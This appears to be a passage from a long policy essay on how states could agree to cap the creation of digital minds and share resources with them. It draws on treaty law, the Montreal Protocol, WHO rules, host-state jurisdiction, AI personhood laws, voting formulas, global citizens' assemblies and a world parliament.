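States sometimes agree to a procedure that can later bind them against their will. Under the UN Charter, an amendment takes effect for every member once two thirds of the members have voted for it and two thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 seats to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All four had ratified the change by 1965, and it then applied to every member, including those that had not ratified it.

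The least populous group of states that could amend the UN Charter consists of the five permanent members and the 124 least populous other members, which together have about a third of humanity. They could in principle write the cap into the Charter for everyone. A member without a permanent seat could not veto the amendment, although the San Francisco conference recorded in 1945 that a state might leave the UN if an amendment changed its duties in a way it could not accept. The United States or China could stop the amendment by not ratifying it.

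The Security Council can act much faster. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had joined. In 2004 Resolution 1540 ordered every state to pass laws that would keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups. Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, objected to the Council making laws for the whole world but voted for the resolution.

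Both resolutions passed unanimously, so no permanent member had refused. They also dealt with private groups that nearly every government feared, and left much of the detail to national law. Even so, two years after Resolution 1540 passed, about 60 states had not submitted their first report under it. The Council could use the same method to impose an emergency cap on companies that copy digital minds, but only if the main host states let it.

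The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten existing limits without asking every parliament again. If they try and fail to reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can adopt an "adjustment", provided they include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries that vote. The adjustment binds every party, even those that voted no, six months after formal notice. In 1990 the parties used an adjustment to replace a plan to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, with a plan to end it by 2000.

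The treaty's parties have always reached consensus on adjustments, so the power to outvote a minority has worked mainly as a threat. That power covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, and a state that dislikes the treaty's direction can withdraw. A settlement could let its parties lower the annual cap by a vote that binds the minority. It should not let them lower the human share from 1% to 0.5% that way, since a state's agreement to one sacrifice is poor evidence that it consents to a larger one.

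A framework convention requires less commitment from states at the start. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe it as a treaty that sets broad duties first and specifies them later in separate agreements called protocols. They recommend a version for AI that also contains firm obligations wherever states already agree, because many framework conventions without such obligations have achieved little. A reluctant host state might accept a general duty to prevent reckless copying and then help negotiate the numbers, but it could still refuse the protocol that contained the cap.

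### When silence counts as consent

The assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) can adopt health regulations that bind every member except those that reject them before a deadline, whereas treaties usually bind only the states that accept them. The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks, have 197 parties, more than the UN has members.

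In June 2024 the assembly adopted amendments by consensus. The amendments created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and committed the WHO to help countries obtain medical supplies. They took effect in September 2025 for most parties, but eleven had rejected them, including the United States, Brazil and Germany. More than a tenth of the world's people live in those eleven countries.

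The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before its deadline. Its health department, HHS, complained that the amendments would have become binding "regardless of our withdrawal from the WHO", and said that health policy should not be left to "unelected global actors". HHS also claimed that they greatly expanded the WHO's authority. The text gives this little support, since countries' duties on medical supplies depend on their own laws and available resources, and a new committee of the parties can only consult and assist. The complaint about procedure is stronger, because a government that had already decided to leave the WHO would have taken on new duties unless it sent a letter rejecting them.

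Seven of the eleven rejected the amendments because they needed approval from their parliaments, and they are expected to accept once they have it. The assembly had made it harder to get this approval in time when, in 2022, it cut the period for rejecting an amendment from 18 months to 10. A shorter deadline makes a rule universal sooner, but it gives the people's representatives less time to examine it.

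The opt-out procedure would suit a yearly cap, because most states host few digital minds and would lose little by staying silent. It would be a poor way to adopt the 1% share. Dozens of overworked ministries might miss the deadline and give up their people's claim to the asteroids, while the host states would certainly opt out in time.

### Pressure without a legal duty

Parties to a treaty that cannot force a state to join can still make it lose trade by staying out. The Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with non-parties, and later in products that contained them, such as refrigerators. South Korea had been expanding its CFC production but joined in 1992, and accounts usually give the trade limits as one reason. The parties also set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs, which helped to bring in China and India. Every UN member eventually joined.

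None of this contradicts Article 34. The trade limits made producing CFCs less profitable for South Korea but did not make it illegal, and South Korea then chose to accept the legal duty. The parties must still keep their other commitments. WTO rules generally forbid discrimination between members, so a ban on digital labour from one country would need to fit an exception, and the negotiators who wrote the exceptions were not considering digital minds.

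The Montreal Protocol's parties could exempt a non-party from trade restrictions if it proved it was meeting the limits. This pressure is fairer than the all-or-nothing terms of the Uruguay Round. A settlement could similarly restrict trade only with states that exceeded the cap, so a state that kept to the cap but rejected the 1% share would face no restrictions.

Pressure on states may work less well for digital minds than it did for CFCs. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed AI treaty, Scher (2025) says the CFC market was worth about $10 billion when states negotiated the Protocol and compares it with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference because it compares sales with the value of a company. Scher roughly guesses that the AI industry is about thirty times as large as the CFC market was. A state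 would therefore give up far more by joining, and the parties would need a far larger threat or reward to persuade it.

Withholding chips is a more precise form of pressure. Scher estimates that about three factories make the core processors in advanced AI chips. If the states that control these factories joined, they could refuse to supply a country that exceeded the cap. If one of those states refused to join, it could use the same pressure against everyone else.

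### Why refusing can pay

One host state's refusal matters because that state can profit from the others' restraint. In a hypothetical case with ten equal host states, each earns $100 billion a year from digital labour if all ten keep the cap. If none does, the extra copies drive down prices and each earns only $60 billion. If only one state stays outside the cap, it can host unlimited digital minds and take customers from the other nine. The table shows what one state would earn.

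| One state's choice | The other nine keep the cap | The other nine have no cap |
|---|---|---|
| Joins and keeps the cap | $100 billion | $40 billion |
| Stays out and faces no penalty | $180 billion | $60 billion |
| Stays out and loses trade worth $100 billion | $80 billion | No parties to impose the penalty |

Without a penalty, the state earns more by staying out, whatever the other nine do. All ten face the same choice, so if each considers only its own earnings, none joins and each earns $60 billion.

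The trade penalty changes this, but only once the other nine have joined. Staying out then earns $80 billion, less than the $100 billion from joining. A state that accepted the cap alone would earn $40 billion and have nobody to help it punish the rest. The treaty could remove this risk by taking effect only after all ten had ratified. But then each state could block it and demand something in return for ratifying, which economists call the holdout problem.

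The nine could afford to pay a single holdout. If one state stays outside without penalty, the other nine earn $90 billion each, and its refusal costs them $90 billion in total. Paying it slightly more than $80 billion would persuade it to join and leave the others a little better off. But they could not pay everyone. If all ten demanded $80 billion, the bill would be $800 billion, twice what the ten together gain from having a cap. Once one state receives such a payment, the other nine have reason to regret signing early.

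The numbers are invented, and real host states are far from equal. A state with most of the hardware would lose more from the fall in prices its own copying caused, and might keep a cap without any treaty. States would still be more tempted to defect here than under the treaty Scher describes, which would stop anyone from building an AI far more capable than humans. Scher argues that a country that built such a system and lost control of it would be destroyed along with everyone else, so it has a selfish reason to hold back. A country that hosted billions of obedient digital workers would mostly get richer, so it would have less reason to hold back.

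### The moral case for binding a minority

Suppose that a procedure could legally bind all 64 refusers. People who think this would be legitimate point to the effects of refusal on everyone else. If unlimited copying in one country pushes wages below subsistence in another, a country that decides for itself is also deciding for its neighbour. Some people will have to live under a rule they oppose, whichever side gets its way. On this view, when a common rule is necessary and people honestly disagree about it, a vote in which everybody had a fair say treats the losers as equals and avoids the veto's fault of counting one state's opinion for more than all the others.

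The refusing state in the table also gains when other states obey a cap. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit when others restrict their own freedom under common rules owe them the same restraint. Robert Nozick rejected this in 1974 with the example of neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. Even if you have enjoyed listening from your window, he argued, you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because you never asked for the entertainment. This objection is less convincing for a government that builds data centres to win the customers its neighbours have turned away, because it seeks the benefit, while Nozick's listener cannot help hearing the broadcasts.

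### The moral case for requiring agreement

Two justifications for majority rule do not cover the 64 states that refuse. John Locke, in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), thought that a majority could decide for a community only because every member had first agreed to belong to it. These states never agreed to form a single people with the other 129. Outvoted citizens can also usually hope to win a later vote, but a settlement with no end date would not give the refusing states another vote.

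On this view, a people's long-term future is the last thing outsiders should decide. A majority can also be wrong. If 129 governments have underestimated how much humans will need, a country that kept its claims could later show what the others lost and might have resources to share with them.

The argument for majority rule depends on harm to other people, so it supports the example settlement's cap much better than its 1% share. The argument for requiring agreement counts mainly against imposing the share, because it depends on what a people permanently gives up. Three kinds of refusing state show where each argument applies.

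### A large refuser

If the United States refused after taking part in the negotiations, it could not fairly object that its views had not been heard. Because it has three quarters of the leading computing power, it could make the cap ineffective for everyone, so the majority would have a strong moral case for demanding that it observe a cap. The majority might be unable to enforce that demand, but American courts and voters could still take it seriously.

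Americans are about 4% of humanity, so if every person has an equal claim to unowned resources, Americans have a claim to 4% of the new supply. Under the settlement, humanity would get 1% of that supply, and Americans would get 0.04%. By refusing, they would keep a claim a hundred times as large, at least on paper.

The same ratio applies to every country, from India to Tuvalu. A government that expected the others to respect its claim would have little reason to join, so requiring everyone's agreement might prevent any settlement on these terms. Supporters of majority rule see this as a fatal defect in the unanimity requirement. It could equally show that 1% is too little for peoples to accept when they are free to decline, in which case outvoting them would only hide the problem.

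### A small refuser

New Zealand rejected the WHO's 2024 amendments on 17 March 2026, two days before its deadline. It had more time than the United States because it had also rejected the rule that shortened the deadline. Foreign Minister Winston Peters said that decisions about New Zealanders' health should be made "from Wellington, not Geneva", as quoted in *17 March 2026 rejection of World Health Organization amendments* (2026), a reply to a request for official documents.

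This is the argument for agreement in its simplest form, but Peters and the health minister, Simeon Brown, rejected the rules without seeking cabinet approval, according to *NZ's rejection of new WHO pandemic rules makes 'no real sense'* (McLennan, 2026). Brown said that New Zealand had not completed the necessary domestic procedures, whereas Peters objected on principle. If a right to refuse belongs to a people, its parliament should at least debate the refusal, as it should debate a permanent acceptance.

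New Zealand has about 5 million people, so exempting it from a cap would normally do the world very little harm. The harm would grow if companies moved their servers there to escape the cap elsewhere. A sensible rule would therefore be based on how many digital minds a refusing state hosts rather than on its population. If each of the 64 refusers hosted no more than 0.05% of the world's digital minds, at most 3.2% would be outside the cap, and the majority could leave all 64 states alone. It would have grounds to act against any state that exceeded the limit.

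### A state left out of the talks

The case for majority rule depends on the losers having had a fair say, and a party that took no part in the decision had none. Taiwan's disputed status kept it out of the Montreal Protocol. It still cut its use of CFCs, partly to protect its exporters from the protocol's trade limits, so in effect it took on the treaty's burdens without a vote.

A country excluded from a settlement would still have reason not to create huge numbers of digital minds, since the harm to others would be the same. But the parties could not claim that it had lost a fair vote. Before pressing it to observe the cap, they would owe it a hearing, its people's portion of the human share and a way to challenge the limit. A government that refused an invitation could not complain of being excluded, but one that could not afford to send a delegate would have better grounds to, and the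 parties could have prevented this by paying the small sum needed for travel and lodging.

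## States that host the digital minds

Most states that might refuse the example settlement could do it little harm, because they have hardly any hardware that could run digital minds. A host state could do far more, since its officials can tax a data centre, seize the machines or cut off their electricity, and its courts can stop anyone else from interfering with them.

Ordinary data already depends on the state that hosts it. In 2012 American prosecutors shut down the file-sharing site Megaupload. LeaseWeb, a Dutch company, kept 630 servers that Megaupload had rented from it, but wiped them about a year later to free up storage because nobody had claimed the contents. If the servers had held the only copies of digital minds, LeaseWeb would have killed those minds unless Dutch law had forbidden it.

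Bostrom and Shulman think societies will need to govern any computer that can house a digital mind, including private ones, because an owner could secretly create, imprison or mistreat minds inside it. They suggest something like the services that protect children from abuse. An inspector could be a digital mind that reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of the visit. But no inspector can examine a private computer unless the host state makes the owner cooperate.

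### Where the computing power is

About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI bases this estimate on customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have the remaining 18%, according to an essay summarised in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). The American share seems to be rising, since the United States received about 78% of the capacity added in the first half of 2026, according to a Hindi-language explainer by the Indian news outlet ABP Live. The same explainer gives India's share of the world total as 1.6%, though India has about 18% of the world's people.

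The older figures of 75% for the United States and 15% for China are for March 2025 and come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025). Its data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, though Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution among countries is broadly representative. China's share is the hardest to measure. Pilz and colleagues found that it reached about 40% at the start of 2022, but they cannot tell whether it was really that high or whether gaps in the data made it appear so. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such figures for China are lower bounds, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power.

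Computing power is only a proxy for where digital minds would be. Most AI chips may run software that nobody considers a mind, and no one knows how much hardware a digital mind would need. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would probably be enough to match the human brain's abilities, given the right software, but the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. At one mind per H100, the United States could host about 12 million digital minds and India about 270,000. Capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate the total would pass the equivalent of 500 million H100s in about three years.

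The list of host states could also change. In May 2025 Epoch AI listed plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a three-gigawatt site in South Korea, though it considered the details very uncertain. The United Arab Emirates has about 11 million inhabitants, so a few large data centres could give it many more digital minds than people.

### Which state's law applies

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to make and enforce rules. A state has jurisdiction over its own territory, which normally includes any data centre there. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain that a state also has some jurisdiction over its nationals abroad, including companies. They examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States, some only planned, and found that American companies operated 18% of them. Those projects accounted for 48% of the total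 investment, because American companies tended to run the largest ones. The figures are rough, since the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half the projects.

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires American providers to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. A country that builds data centres to house digital minds could likewise find a foreign government giving orders to the company running them. Richardson and colleagues note that governments' claims of authority can overlap, and that which government prevails depends on enforcement power, company cooperation and existing agreements.

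A state may also regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its territory. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month while its servers kept running elsewhere. A country whose workers lost their jobs to foreign digital minds could similarly bar those minds from its market, but it could not switch them off if they ran on servers abroad.

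The state that registers a ship, aircraft or satellite has jurisdiction over it. Shipowners often choose a state with lenient rules, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage.

### Copies, satellites and data embassies

Suppose an American company creates a digital mind in Texas, runs it in Ireland and keeps a copy in Singapore. If Ireland orders the company to shut the mind down, the copy in Singapore survives. If an American court orders the company to delete every copy while Irish law protects the mind, the company must break one country's law. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. A court in Singapore might therefore have to decide whether the copy owes a debt the mind in Ireland incurred.

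The example settlement limits how many minds each state may create but not how many it may host. This leaves unclear how to count a mind that moves, because a company would usually move it by copying it and deleting the original. If each arrival counted as a new creation, an ordinary transfer between two data centres would use up part of the annual cap. If arrivals did not count, companies could create minds in a country outside the treaty and bring them in. A cap on the number of minds running in each state at any time would solve this problem, but inspectors would have to check it continuously.

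The cap also applies only to minds created on a state's territory, and no state has territory in orbit. Orbital computing has begun on a small scale. The American company Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025, and in January 2026 SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object retains jurisdiction over it and any personnel on board, so it would make little difference whether a digital mind counted as equipment or crew. A separate convention lets the states involved in a launch agree which of them registers the object, so a company could look for a state with lenient rules, as shipowners do. To cover minds in orbit, the settlement would have to apply the cap to hardware registered by a state as well as to hardware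 on its territory.

A data embassy is another way to separate territory from control. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of essential government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg so that the state could keep functioning after a cyberattack or an invasion. The agreement makes the premises inviolable, much like an ordinary embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission, although the machines still depend on Luxembourg's electricity.

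If Estonia ran digital minds in its data embassy in Luxembourg, they would be on Luxembourg's territory, but Luxembourg could not send inspectors to count them. The simplest remedy would be to count them against Estonia's cap. Without such a rule, a host state could rent out server halls to foreign governments and truthfully report that it did not know what was inside. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign states run data centres there under their own laws.

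### Laws that deny AI legal personality

Idaho passed a law in 2022 providing that AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" in the state. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 proposed to declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company.

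These laws could affect real data centres. Epoch AI lists a planned site for about 110,000 AI chips in Ellendale, North Dakota, where a digital mind could not own any part of the settlement's 99% under state law.

National laws mostly deny AI systems legal personhood without mentioning AI. China's Civil Code, for example, recognises natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations, and an AI system is none of these. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but in 2020 it called legal personality for AI unnecessary. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, raised the idea again in a 2025 discussion paper without recommending it. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that existing company law might offer a way round such limits by letting software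 control a company that has no human members.

A legislature can repeal any of these laws by an ordinary vote, so they are much easier to correct than a permanent treaty. A treaty could override the American state laws, because the US Constitution places treaties above them. However, ratification requires two thirds of the senators present, so the 34 senators from 17 states could block it even with all 100 present.

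Host states' laws also affect what a later settlement would cost. If companies spend years buying and selling digital minds as property, they may demand compensation when a treaty makes those minds legal persons. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire, it set aside £20 million for slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

A country could grant digital minds legal personality, perhaps to attract the companies that make them. Courts usually recognise a company formed under another country's law, but Utah's law would stop its courts from recognising an AI's legal personality in the same way. A digital mind might then be a legal person in one jurisdiction and property in another before any international conference had discussed its status.

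### How many votes for 500 million digital minds?

If votes in an international body depend on population, its delegates must decide whether to count digital minds. Suppose a state of 50 million people hosts all of the world's 500 million digital minds. The world has 8.3 billion people. The table shows the host's share of the votes under several ways of counting.

| How the digital minds count | Host's counted population | Share of all votes | Votes per human citizen, compared with other states |
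|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 million | 0.6% | The same |
| One tenth of a person each | 100 million | 1.2% | 2 times as many |
| Three fifths of a person each | 350 million | 4.1% | 7 times as many |
| One person each | 550 million | 6.3% | 11 times as many |

The last column matters most if the digital minds have no say in how their government votes. If each mind counted as one person, the host's 50 million citizens would have as much weight as 550 million people elsewhere. Penrose's square-root rule would reduce this advantage but still give the host 3.3 times as many votes as it would have without the minds.

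The problem is worse if the minds are spread across countries as AI computing power is today, because the United States would host 72% of them. It would have a majority of the world's votes once there were about 17 billion digital minds, or two per human, and just over two thirds once there were 100 billion.

If digital minds had a one in ten chance of being conscious, counting each as a tenth of a person might be a sensible way to weigh their interests. But using that count to allocate votes would give the extra votes to the host state's government, which could use them against those interests.

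The host could also create more votes. If it doubled its digital population to a billion before the count, its share under the last rule would rise from 6.3% to 11.3%. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, to remove the incentive to make them. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make owners often delete older minds and replace them with newer ones, so few of the minds counted in a census might still exist by the time of the vote.

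### The three-fifths clause

The US Constitution of 1787 allocated seats in the House of Representatives according to each state's free population plus three fifths of its enslaved population, so states gained seats for people they did not let vote. In the 1790 census, Virginia and Pennsylvania had similar free populations, about 455,000 and 431,000, but Virginia also had about 293,000 enslaved people, while Pennsylvania had fewer than 4,000. Virginia received 19 seats and Pennsylvania 13.

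The clause also increased the slaveholding states' votes for president. The historian Garry Wills has argued that Thomas Jefferson owed the clause at least 12 of his 73 electoral votes in 1800. Without them he would have lost to John Adams, who had 65.

Counting enslaved people in full, rather than at three-fifths, would have given their owners even more power. Southern delegates wanted the full count, and many northerners wanted none. After abolition, the southern states' whole Black population counted toward their representation, but by the early twentieth century those states had prevented most Black citizens from voting. White southerners thus gained seats from people they kept from voting. The Fourteenth Amendment provided for reducing a state's representation if it denied men the vote, but Congress never enforced this.

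The comparison is imperfect because enslaved people were unquestionably human, whereas it is uncertain whether any digital mind will be conscious. A defender of counting digital minds could also point out that children count towards seats in Congress although they cannot vote. But children usually have parents who care about them, and they get the vote when they grow up. A digital mind's government might mainly represent the company that owned it, and the digital mind might never get the vote.

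The rule in the Fourteenth Amendment would work better for host states than any fraction. A state that gave its digital minds no vote would receive no votes for them, so the example state would count as 50 million. Giving the minds a vote would not fully solve the problem because, as Bostrom and Shulman warn, someone could mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause. In a settlement between humans and digital minds, a simpler reason to count only humans is that the vote is meant to show what humanity accepts, and digital minds are the other side in the negotiation. They need their own negotiators, and their host state cannot fill that role because it profits from their work.

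### Recusal, extra votes or equal votes

Even without votes for its digital minds, a host state has a large financial interest in the outcome. One remedy is for the state to recuse itself from the vote, as a judge does from a case involving her own investments. The UN Charter similarly requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, although permanent members have often ignored this rule.

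Recusing host states from a vote on the settlement as a whole would be a mistake. If the United States and China withdrew, about 21% of humanity would be unrepresented, and the states with about 82% of AI computing power would have little reason to enforce the result. The remaining voters would not be impartial either. A country without data centres might support a very low cap because the burden would fall on others, or demand a large human share because it expected to receive part of the money.

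Host states might instead ask for extra votes, because they would have to implement the cap and would lose income from it. Extra votes would reward them for building more data centres before the conference, and the reward would be greatest for the states with the strongest interest in a loose cap. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, offers a better model. The ten members most advanced in nuclear technology have places on its 35-member board, but each has only one vote. Host states could similarly have guaranteed seats on a technical committee, with one vote each.

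For decisions on the size of the cap and the human share, the best choice is to give a host the same votes as a state with as many people and no data centres. Under a double majority of two thirds, the United States and China together could not block a proposal without the support of other states with at least 12% of humanity. India's support would be enough.

Recusal still makes sense when the body decides whether a particular host has undercounted its digital minds. The host could give evidence and appeal, but its delegate would not vote on the finding.

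## Citizens' assemblies and a world parliament

Governments cast the votes under every voting formula. People might instead take part through an assembly chosen by lot, an elected world parliament or a referendum. Of these, organisers have so far tried only the assembly on a world scale.

### Drawing a sample of the world

A global citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery from the whole world to deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers usually use stratified sampling, in which they divide the population by traits such as region, age and education, then draw from each group in proportion to its size. The organisers of the first global assembly, held in 2021 on the climate and ecological crisis, started with a map because nobody has a list of everyone on Earth.

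An algorithm picked 100 points around the world at random, with populous areas more likely to be chosen. Near each point, a local organisation recruited four to six candidates, which produced a pool of 675 people. A second lottery then chose one person for each point, so that the group matched the world's population in gender, age, education and attitude to climate change. According to *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), about a third of those chosen had never been to school or had left before they were 12.

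The organisers hope to draw 1,000 points one day, according to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. The table shows how many seats various states could expect at today's populations. The last column gives each of the 193 UN members one seat and divides the remaining 807 by population.

| | Share of humanity | 100 seats | 1,000 seats | 1,000 seats, at least one per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 18% | 18 | 178 | 145 |
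| China | 17% | 17 | 170 | 138 |
| United States | 4.2% | 4 | 42 | 35 |
| The 65 least populous states together | 0.9% | 1 | 9 | 73 |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In an assembly of 100, a country needs about 83 million people to expect one seat. There is a 39% chance that none of the 65 smallest states would have a member. Tuvalu could expect a seat in about one of every 8,900 such assemblies. Luck also affects larger countries. The 2021 lottery selected members from 49 countries and territories, including Singapore and Belgium, but none from Japan or Mexico, which each have well over 100 million people. None of the Pacific islands had a member, although they are among the places climate change threatens most.

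A small assembly is also a poor guide to close questions. If humanity were evenly divided between a 1% and a 10% share, a random group of 100 would split 55 to 45 or wider more than a third of the time. With 1,000 members, a gap that large would appear only about once in 600 draws. But a larger assembly would not correct a bias in the evidence that all its members hear. Several assemblies with different experts would be a better check, because organisers could see whether they reached the same conclusion.

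### The climate assembly of 2021

Ninety-nine people took part, and 98 stayed until the end, according to the organisers' own report, Global Assembly (2022). They met online for 68 hours between October and December 2021, mostly in groups of four to six from nearby time zones. English was the common language, and members who did not speak it relied on interpreters. Some interpreters shortened long personal stories to a sentence, and one member from South Asia heard an interpreter replace a speaker's opinions with his own.

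The members wrote a declaration and approved it by majority vote. In it, they called on governments to enforce the Paris climate agreement, share the burden according to each country's means and past emissions, add the right to a healthy environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and legally protect nature from "ecocide". Members presented a first version on the opening day of COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had endorsed the project the month before.

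Curato and colleagues found little evidence that any of this influenced climate policy. No government or UN body had commissioned the assembly, so none was obliged to respond to it. Its question, how humanity could address the crisis fairly and effectively, was so broad that the answers seldom matched anything the diplomats were negotiating. The organisers did not expect to affect the talks directly in the first year. They wanted to prove that a global assembly was possible, and they did. Of the members who answered the evaluators' survey, 97% called the experience quite or very valuable. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, but her team reported its faults frankly.

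One fault was that some members were colleagues or friends of their recruiters, although the rules required at least two degrees of separation between members and the local organisations that found them. The pandemic had ruled out knocking on doors in many places. A recruiter in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street, and recruiters in authoritarian countries found it hard to invite random people to a political event.

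More seriously, an assembly with diverse members may still hear a narrow range of arguments. At selection, 32% of members did not regard climate change as a global crisis, yet the evaluators found no climate denial in the group discussions they studied. Radical criticism of capitalism was also absent, possibly because the expert committee had favoured measures that could begin within five years. Similarly, if the organisers of an assembly on digital minds asked only how to divide resources with such minds, members would have little chance to argue that nobody should create them.

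### Food, genomes and AI

Tech Policy Press reports that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, backed by Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu among others, launched in New York in September 2024. Its first global panel met online between January and March 2026 to discuss food and climate change. *The Civic Assembly*, published by the Global Citizens' Assembly, describes a lottery that caps the seats for any country or region, includes at least 60 countries and gives slightly more places to countries vulnerable to climate change. These rules spread the seats more widely, but someone has to decide who deserves extra places. In an assembly on digital minds, countries without data centres and countries with many would both have a case for more seats.

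In 42 hours, the 105 members agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support, according to Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026). One recommendation would reserve at least three quarters of farm subsidies for sustainable methods. Support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the discussions. An officer of the Iswe Foundation, which helped to organise the assembly, wrote this account, and no independent evaluation has yet confirmed it. The organisers wanted the recommendations to inform the UN climate talks, but the November 2026 conference ended without a deal, according to Common Dreams' *'COP32 Must Not Repeat This Betrayal,' Campaigners Say After Failed Climate Summit*.

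Genome editing is a closer parallel to a settlement with digital minds, because it too could change the future of the species. Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed a global assembly that would meet for a week or more, hear experts and advocates, and report on whether the world needs common principles for regulating the technology. Two of them, writing in The Conversation, suggested at least 100 members. Australia held a national citizens' jury on the subject in 2021, but the global assembly does not appear to have met. By 2025 the political scientist John Dryzek, a leading advocate of such assemblies, had become more cautious about choosing members by lottery. His *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing* (2025) concludes that random sampling does not necessarily produce representative conversations and recommends deliberately including more people with marginal views.

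No global citizens' assembly on AI appears to have met by late 2026 either, although an essay in Fortune (2023) proposed one to draft a universal bill of rights to guide AI's development. The most developed plan is now for a "citizens' track" beside the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Davies (2026), in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, wants the Dialogue's organisers to create "docking points", occasions when they would have to consider the results of public deliberations around the world. That would remedy a weakness of the 2021 assembly, which had no formal route into the talks, but governments would still make the decision.

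The Fortune essay also suggested using AI to help an assembly's members understand the issues. Machine translation could have reduced the 2021 members' trouble with interpreters. In a negotiation with digital minds, though, the AI translators and tutors might belong to the other side, or to companies that profit from it. At a minimum, human interpreters would need to check samples of the AI's work.

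### An elected world parliament

Voters could instead elect people to decide for them. In *Toward Global Parliament* (2001), the American international lawyers Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss proposed that 20 to 30 countries from different regions create a directly elected assembly by treaty and let others join later. They expected its elections to give it influence before governments gave it much formal power. Such a parliament could start without the great powers' agreement, but it could not give up the claims of people in countries that had not joined.

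The Campaign for a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly, founded in 2007, wants to start a world parliament inside the UN. The General Assembly could create the new body by an ordinary vote, as it created the scientific panel on AI, without amending the UN Charter. At first, national parliaments could send some of their own members, including opposition members, who seldom have a voice in diplomacy. The body would only advise, since the General Assembly could hardly give it power over states that the General Assembly itself lacks.

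Jo Leinen, a former member of the European Parliament, and Andreas Bummel, who leads the campaign, describe later stages in *A World Parliament* (2018). Direct elections would gradually replace appointment. Eventually the elected chamber would pass binding world laws together with the General Assembly, which would become a second chamber representing states. The plan resembles a double majority, except that elected members would replace a population count.

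If seats were strictly proportional to population, a parliament of 800 would have about 142 members from India and none from Tuvalu. Most designs therefore give small countries more seats per person, as the European Parliament does. Germany has 96 seats there, one for about every 870,000 people, and Malta has 6, one for about every 94,000. If each UN member had one of the 800 seats and the other 607 were allocated in proportion to the square root of population, India would have about 29, China 28, the United States 14 and Tuvalu 1. Each Indian member would represent some 50 million people, and the member for Tuvalu fewer than 10,000.

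Even if seats were distributed fairly, the elections could still be unfair. Many autocracies hold elections, but their rulers can silence opponents or decide who may stand. The parliament could either leave these countries' seats empty, which would exclude most of humanity, or accept members whom their governments had in effect chosen.

### How the European Parliament gained its powers

Supporters of a world parliament often point out that the European Parliament also began as an appointed body with little power. National parliaments sent its first 78 members, who met in 1952 to supervise a common market in coal and steel. They could dismiss the market's executive by a two-thirds vote but could not make laws. Treaties in 1970 and 1975 gave the Parliament some control over the budget, and voters first elected its members directly in 1979.

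A year later, the European Court of Justice struck down a regulation on isoglucose, a sweetener, because ministers had adopted it without waiting for the Parliament's opinion. The Parliament could therefore use its right to give advice to delay a law. From 1993 it could veto laws in some fields, and since 2009 it has decided most EU laws jointly with ministers from the member states.

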